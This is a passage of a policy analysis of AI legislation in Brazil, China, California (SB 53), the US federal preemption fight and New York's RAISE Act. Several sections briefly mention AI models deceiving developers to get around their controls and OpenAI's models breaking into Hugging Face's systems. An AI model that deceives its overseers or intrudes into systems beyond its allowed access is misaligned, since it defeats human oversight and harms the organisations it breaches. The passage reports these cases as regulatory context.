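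Musicians, writers and other artists backed the bill because it would require AI developers to pay for the copyrighted works they use, a reason that had little to do with safety or discrimination. Caldero (2026) reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that this provision was still in the bill in November 2026. Platforms and technology companies opposed the payments. The copyright rules gave the bill famous supporters, but they also gave large foreign developers a financial reason to fight it, even if they could accept its safety rules.

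The bill has been stuck in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later, Congress delayed the vote again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in campaigns.

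### China

Chinese companies rarely oppose a government proposal in public, and China's legislature does not publish lists of supporters and opponents as California does. Officials invite comments on many drafts, but most submissions remain private. A company that stays silent may agree with a proposal, may have lobbied a ministry directly, or may see no benefit in speaking up.

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI that would have required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could guarantee. Under the final rules, which took effect that August, developers must take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, and research that does not reach the public is exempt. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, and other ministries wanted to promote the industry, so the changes probably had several causes.

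Chinese academics have considered stricter rules for powerful models. In August 2023 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that would have required developers to get a licence for AI on a "negative list" of risky products. In March 2024 scholars from several universities published another draft, which would have imposed extra duties for "critical" AI, including foundation models above a certain scale, and reduced the liability of open-source developers. Neither text was an official bill, and experts may propose a rule because they believe in it or because they expect officials to want it.

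China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan included only work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The plans include no reason for the change, which may stem from worries about falling behind the United States. China has continued to adopt narrower measures, including compulsory labels for AI-generated content from September 2025 and a provision on AI risks in its cybersecurity law from January 2026.

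Zhipu AI joined American and European developers in signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary domestic commitments that December to test their models and protect them against attack. A government-backed industry alliance organised the domestic ones, so refusing may have been difficult. Like a signature on the EU's code, these commitments are poor evidence of what the companies would say about a binding law if they could speak freely.

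### Domestic developers, legislatures and the issues that drew people in

Governments with domestic AI developers have companies to protect, as France and Germany showed in 2023 when they supported Mistral and Aleph Alpha. South Korea's choice of ministers suggests that such companies can also gain influence without lobbying in public. But South Korea passed a frontier provision, while Britain did not, although it has no independent developer of comparable models (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company). British ministers argued that this lack was a reason not to pass a law, because the country would have no domestic alternative if foreign companies withheld their models.

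The most capable models used in Brazil also come from abroad, but domestic industry still opposed the bill because it covers companies that use AI, including CNI members that would never train a frontier model. A law restricted to the largest developers might have met less resistance from these companies, but it would also have lost many of the artists and rights groups that supported the general bill.

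Legislative procedure affected which of these groups could change a draft. Brazilian senators negotiated over individual provisions, so platforms and artists each won some of what they wanted in the same bill. Canadian critics could explain their objections to a public committee but could not make the government rewrite the bill in time. The British government largely controls which bills get parliamentary time, so ControlAI did not get a vote on binding rules even though it recruited more than a hundred parliamentarians. In Japan and China, officials and invited experts did much of the bargaining before outsiders saw a draft.

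Copyright brought in people with no previous interest in AI safety more often than any other issue. It gave Brazil's bill more supporters, helped to delay Britain's and caused a separate dispute in Japan. Canadian unions cared about jobs, and governments in all six countries worried about competitiveness. Britain was the only one of the six where fear of superintelligence brought together a large, organised group of legislators, who were asking for a law their government had already promised.

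## California's SB 53 in 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom asked three people to advise on how California should regulate frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which aimed to prevent much the same catastrophes. But SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. Where people changed their positions between the two bills, the change is therefore evidence of what they had objected to in SB 1047.

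### The expert report

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harm is. It reasoned that rules based on limited evidence might prove useless, but that by the time the evidence was strong it might be too late to act. It therefore recommended rules that would produce evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices, and outsiders would be able to check it.

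One of their historical examples was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about its products. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but cited an index on which large developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to report serious incidents and users to be able to report them too. They suggested protecting employees who report a danger even if their company has broken no law. They called outside risk assessment "essential" and wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because terms of service often let companies ban people who test their models. They said little about liability, as Transformer noted in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

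Li, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed these principles as a co-lead of the report. She did not thereby endorse SB 53, because the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". *What They Are Saying*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, acknowledges this and quotes eight supporters, none of them Li. Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, praised SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a "blueprint" for transparency measures that generate evidence.

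### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

SB 53 began as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before the final report came out. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains, so the May vote doesn't show support for them.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
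|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write before training, publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Testing before release | Required | No set tests; publish summaries of any risk assessments under the plan |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release forbidden | No ban |
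| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Compliance audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
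| Liability for harm | Attorney general could sue for damages | Nothing new |

Under SB 53, a developer largely sets its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. A large developer's plan, called a frontier AI framework, must describe how the company decides a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

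People harmed by a model can still sue under existing law, and SB 53 may help them indirectly. Transformer suggested that published frameworks could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

SB 53 also covers some dangers that arise before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

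### Cuts between July and September

Legislators weakened the bill considerably during the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a second hearing on 11 September, lists the changes since the committee had approved the bill in July. Among them, legislators:

- removed the compliance audits
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
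- raised the revenue threshold fivefold
- dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules
- limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm
- replaced the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers with annual advice to the legislature from another department
- let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view

One change made the bill stricter, by adding the short reports required of developers below the revenue threshold.

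Removing the audits took away the state's main way to verify what companies published. The experts had mostly discussed independent evaluations, which the final law does not require either. Large developers only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

It is unclear who asked for each cut. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry, but his office did not respond and the legislature refused to release them. The newspaper found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, but it is unclear from that figure whether the company argued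 for or against the cuts.

Under the final law's narrower definition of an incident, a company must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 therefore did not require the company to report it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Positions before the bill passed

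| Actor | SB 1047 | SB 53 before passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Between neutral and support | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | None registered; asked for another way to comply |
| Google and Meta | Oppose | None registered |
| a16z | Oppose | None registered; argued against state AI laws |
| CalChamber | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |

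Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after legislators removed the bill's audit requirement. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It feared that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

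Anthropic clearly supported the bill this time, but the bill required little change from the company, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. Requiring competitors to do the same could even help Anthropic commercially. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that the company still saw gaps in the compute threshold and wanted more detailed requirements for testing.

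OpenAI's main contribution was a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with the federal government on testing, so it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. Californians would have lost much of what SB 53 offered, because developers disclose less to the public under the EU code.

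The letter does not mention SB 53, and OpenAI did not register a position on it. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company had lobbied against the bill, so its position was probably close to "oppose unless amended". The final law grants a small part of the request. The Office of Emergency Services can accept federal rules in place of California's incident reporting rules if the federal rules are at least as strict, but signing the EU code is not a substitute.

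At the September hearing, the committee's Republican vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position. He replied, "I can't speak for them". Google and Meta had written against SB 1047, so their silence on SB 53 suggests weaker opposition, though they may have lobbied in private or left the lobbying to trade associations. Transformer heard that opponents were mostly complaining directly to Wiener's office about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Two senior a16z officials argued publicly that state AI laws could violate the US Constitution by restricting trade between states, as Shapiro (2025) reported in *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

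The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments but still wanted changes. They complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", though $1 million is the maximum and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified.

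The associations also objected that the bill left out small developers of dangerous models, and quoted the expert report's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. They did not mention that Bommasani and colleagues thought a revenue threshold might be appropriate if legislators wanted to protect startups. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to protect startups by exempting smaller developers.

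The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, but in the letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the September text.

Supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and an ironworkers' council also supported the bill, but the analyses do not include their reasons. Some supporters cared at least as much about CalCompute as about the safety rules. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, testified for the cluster, noting that Stanford had about 300 advanced AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. The University of California, the preferred host for CalCompute, also supported the bill.

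### An opponent who changed sides

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, was a prominent critic of SB 1047. In August 2025 he praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality" and its legislative restraint. He told Transformer that the bill would do little for Americans worried about losing their jobs or about chatbots harming teenagers, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

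Ball had no company to protect from the new duties, so his change of mind is better evidence about the texts of the two bills than a company's silence. But it is one person's view, and he also thought the lack of federal leadership made a state law more worthwhile.

### Why opposition weakened

The simplest explanation for the weaker opposition is that opponents had objected to SB 1047's stronger provisions. SB 53 does not forbid any release, require any particular test, or let the attorney general sue for damages when a model causes harm. Both were state bills that used the same compute threshold and regulated models instead of their uses, so those features cannot explain the change.

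CalChamber's letters support this reading. In 2024 it complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of high-risk applications, but in 2025 it asked Wiener to "focus on model risk, not developer size". Whether a law regulated models or their uses does not seem to have been its main concern.

Newsom's change of position is similar. Both main objections in his veto message also apply to SB 53, which places its main duties on even fewer companies because it adds a revenue threshold. But he had also demanded a law based on evidence, and the expert report let him say he now had one.

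The comparison cannot isolate the effect of liability because legislators dropped liability, the release ban and the testing duty at the same time. Liability was not the only objection, since the trade associations still opposed a bill without it.

There are other explanations for the weaker opposition. Large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the new duties added little to their obligations. Some may have expected Congress to override state laws. An attempt had failed that summer, but Congress could try again, and OpenAI (2025) was publicly calling for national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Opponents may also have thought they would lose. Newsom had commissioned the report, his staff had helped negotiate the text, and Ball put the chance that he would sign the bill at roughly 75%.

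Legislators' votes only partly support the idea that SB 53 gained supporters because it was milder than SB 1047. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047.

### Praise after the signature

OpenAI expressed support for SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. By August 2026 the company was calling the law "an important foundation for frontier AI safety in California", as Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group OpenAI had subpoenaed during its legal fight with Elon Musk, found the company's account of its support "a little funny".

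OpenAI also asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other companies' systems, and strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competitors that would struggle to afford them, but might also be necessary. The effect on startups would depend on whether legislators kept the $500 million threshold for the new duties.

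That summer OpenAI also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Anthropic now argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments might need legal power to "block or deter dangerous deployments", though in 2024 it had asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before a model caused harm.

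## The attempt to block state AI laws, May 2025 to spring 2026

In May 2025, the same month California's Senate first passed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing laws of that kind for ten years. This would have been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt by setting a national rule that states may not exceed, or by barring state rules without setting its own. It can also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage.

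People who agree on what AI laws should require can still disagree about preemption. Two legislators may both want developers to publish safety plans, but one may trust Congress to require them while the other expects Congress to do nothing. A company that is content with SB 53 may worry that the other 49 states will each pass a different version. A conservative governor and a consumer group can also both defend a state's right to pass AI laws, even if only one of them likes the laws it passes.

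### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The ban was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Trump's tax and spending programme. It came at the end of a passage on modernising the Commerce Department's computers, and barred states and cities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. That day Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, warned that the clause could "instantly wipe out dozens of state-level AI laws". Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, wrote that it would have stopped more than 1,000 pending state bills.

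The proposed block on state AI laws had narrow exceptions. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, lists exceptions for criminal penalties, laws that apply to everyone, and measures that promote innovation. Someone injured by a model could therefore still have sued for ordinary negligence, but no state could have enforced a law like SB 53, which applies specifically to AI developers.

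Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explained. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. According to Roll Call (2025), his version of 5 June offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI regulations. BEAD, a $42 billion federal programme for extending broadband internet, would distribute the money.

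Cruz's committee called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. But Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the text let the administration rescind a state's existing broadband grants and restore them only if the state agreed to the pause. If he was right, a state with many unconnected rural homes would have had little choice but to agree.

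### The deal between Blackburn and Cruz

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the ban. Tennessee is home to Nashville's music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from AI copies of their voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause instead. It would have let states keep laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

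That condition could have cancelled the exception. A law against AI voice copying restricts AI and little else, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. According to one critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, called the deal "a massive loophole to protect Big Tech companies".

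Blackburn abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the ban altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, and Trump signed the budget bill without the ban three days later.

The margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because it was going to fail anyway, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Markup (2025) counted only "a handful of Republicans" who had opposed it beforehand, but that was enough to defeat it because the Senate had 53 Republicans and the Democrats were united. In the House, where the bill had passed by a single vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the bill if the ban remained, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

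### Who wanted the ban and who fought it

The ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it, as did INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (TechCrunch, 2025) lists three more supporters: Sam Altman of OpenAI, the venture investor Marc Andreessen of a16z, and Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril.

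Not all of these supporters had reason to fear frontier laws. Most startups in a16z's portfolio were too small to be covered by a law like SB 53, but they could easily face state rules on hiring software, chatbots or deepfakes, which the ban would also have removed.

The opponents were more varied. Forty state attorneys general objected, as Cantwell noted in a Senate Commerce Committee (2025) release. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the ban. State legislators from both parties, unions, musicians, child-safety groups and AI safety groups also opposed it.

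Few of the ban's opponents mentioned catastrophic risk. Cantwell wanted states to be able to "fight robocalls, deepfakes and provide safe autonomous vehicle laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and some worried about their states' internet grants. *Stop AI Preemption*, written by Branch for the consumer group Public Citizen, listed discrimination and AI surveillance. The ban threatened so many kinds of law that people with no interest in frontier models had a reason to oppose it. A ban limited to frontier AI laws would probably have faced a much smaller coalition.

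Unlike the other leading developers, Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though it did not oppose preemption in general. In a *New York Times* opinion article in June 2025, Dario Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He asked Congress to require developers to publish their safety policies, and accepted that such a federal standard could then replace state laws.

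### The second attempt, through the defence bill

By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to another Center for American Progress report. The bill was a natural choice because most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of it, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

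Supporters now talked less about pausing state laws and more about setting a national rule. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. Major developers supported a federal standard, and Sacks led a late push to add preemption to the bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

The opposition had also stayed together. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers as opponents. Neenan (2025) reported that several Republican governors and members of Congress were again "fiercely opposed". On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. He added that Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall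 in Congress* (2025).

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws nine days later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the order and blamed Congress for making it necessary. In the institute's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, he says the White House had to carry AI policy "largely on its own".

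*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives instructions to federal agencies. A June commentary for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that most of the agencies had missed their deadlines.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
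| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department: deny those states some of the remaining broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Guidance incomplete at the end of September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft published in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Still waiting for the list in late June |
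| White House advisers: recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework published in March |

The president can direct agencies but cannot repeal a state's law. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) wrote that the order "does not have the force of law", and another firm, Gibson Dunn (2025), advised companies to keep complying with state rules. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The FCC's powers extend to communications companies, so Tech Policy Press argued that it could not impose a disclosure standard on AI developers.

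The funding condition is also doubtful. Congress had already appropriated the broadband money without any condition about AI, and Cruz had tried and failed to add one in his bill. Conditions on federal money must also relate to the programme that provides it. This is probably why the order requires Commerce to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks, as a lawyer suggested in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

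The order names only one state law, Colorado's act against discrimination by algorithms, but its criteria could cover frontier laws too. Commerce's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and SB 53 works mainly by requiring disclosure. California was also the most exposed state, having enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

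The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI from the legislation that the advisers were to recommend, but not from the instructions on lawsuits and funding. However, the White House said it would not target laws protecting children and consumers.

### Lawsuits and broadband money in 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law that required companies to prevent discrimination by software used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to promote diversity. This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state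 AI law, according to PPC Land (2026).

Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. Legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. The administration won quickly, but this is poor evidence that frontier laws are in danger, because SB 53 has no rules on discrimination and the equal-protection argument would not apply to it. The Justice Department had also relied on a company to bring the case, and would find it harder to sue alone.

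In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case. Deepfakes were one of the dangers that had turned Republicans against the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

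In March, the Commerce Department delayed its guidance on $21 billion of broadband money, including which states would be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it directed some of the money to homes and businesses without service. On 30 September states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay affected states whether or not they had AI laws.

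AI bills in Louisiana came to a halt in May after the White House threatened the state's funding (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, 2026). The threat alone may have been enough to stop them, but it had less effect elsewhere. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed a frontier bill almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent" (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

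The FTC released its draft statement four months late. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft would treat some AI companies as deceptive if they distorted their models' answers, for instance to serve an undisclosed ideology. Stateline pointed out that the Colorado provision the draft targeted no longer existed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected in a comment that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws "that Congress has not displaced".

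### The case for one national rule, and the reply

A developer trains a model once and releases it across the country. If California requires a safety test, users in Texas get the tested model too, although Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders". This argument is stronger for frontier laws than for most other AI laws, because a company can change how its hiring software works in one state but can hardly train a separate frontier model for each. The federal government also has intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that no state agency can match.

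The executive order also says that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on startups. That is a reasonable complaint about laws on hiring or chatbots, but frontier laws mostly exempt startups. Large developers can also comply with several similar disclosure laws by following the strictest one. The patchwork would become a serious problem if states imposed incompatible requirements, but the Illinois bill borrowed from California's and New York's laws.

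The best reply is that a national rule would be better but doesn't exist. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* calls uniformity a "sensible" goal but describes state laws as "the only enforceable guardrails" against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse. The 2025 ban would have overridden those laws with no federal standard to replace them. Its supporters could argue that the ban would have given Congress time to write one, but it would also have given companies less reason to want one, since they were asking for a federal law largely to escape the state laws.

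A weak federal standard could do almost as much damage as a ban on state laws. If Congress required only a one-page report and forbade states to ask for more, developers would have fewer duties than under SB 53. The effect of a federal standard therefore depends largely on how strict it is and which state laws it displaces. In 2026 Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

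Some of the ban's opponents were willing to have Congress set the rules. In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft bill that would override state laws that conflict with it. That September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

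## New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to March 2026

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, are both Democrats. The version both houses passed in June was stricter than California's SB 53. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording in 2026.

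### The bill that passed in June

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, put safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

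The bill also forbade a developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek penalties or ask a court to stop a violation.

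Gounardes compared these safeguards to seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 White House commitments and had released models without publishing safety information.

The bill that passed did not require annual independent audits or protect whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) states that it did both, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes an audit. The two law firms may have relied on an earlier version, since legislators amended the bill twice before the vote.

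### Chapter amendments

New York's legislature can wait to send the governor a bill it has passed, and Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act. Once a governor receives a bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree to "chapter amendments", as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* explains. With chapter amendments, the governor signs the original bill, and legislators pass a second bill with the agreed changes when they return in January.

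Hochul called for the RAISE Act to be delivered to her in the second week of December and sent the sponsors a draft that crossed out the entire text. Lapowsky, a freelance journalist, first reported this in Transformer, citing two people who had seen the draft. One of them described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of California's law, and that a veto looked likely if Hochul refused to change her position. She and the legislators reached a deal by 19 December.

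The second house passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments postponed the law to 1 January 2027, but the original June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul first signed it. On a literal reading, the June text, including its ban on dangerous models, was therefore in force for eight days.

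The process gave the bill's opponents six more months to make their case and left them far fewer people to persuade. While the bill was before the legislature, 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Those letters counted for less once the decision depended on Hochul and a few negotiators. The public could not read her draft or the sponsors' replies, and most of what reporters learned about the talks came from anonymous sources. Legislators published and voted on the agreed amendments, but the text does not show who asked for each change.

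Bores told Transformer that he had privately given the leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and another before introducing the bill. Some responded in detail. He complained that Californian venture capital groups had chosen not to respond and were now spending money to defeat the bill.

### Three versions of the law

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
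|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same as the proposal |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
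| Stolen model weights | Report if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report only after harm | Report only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | None | None reported | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

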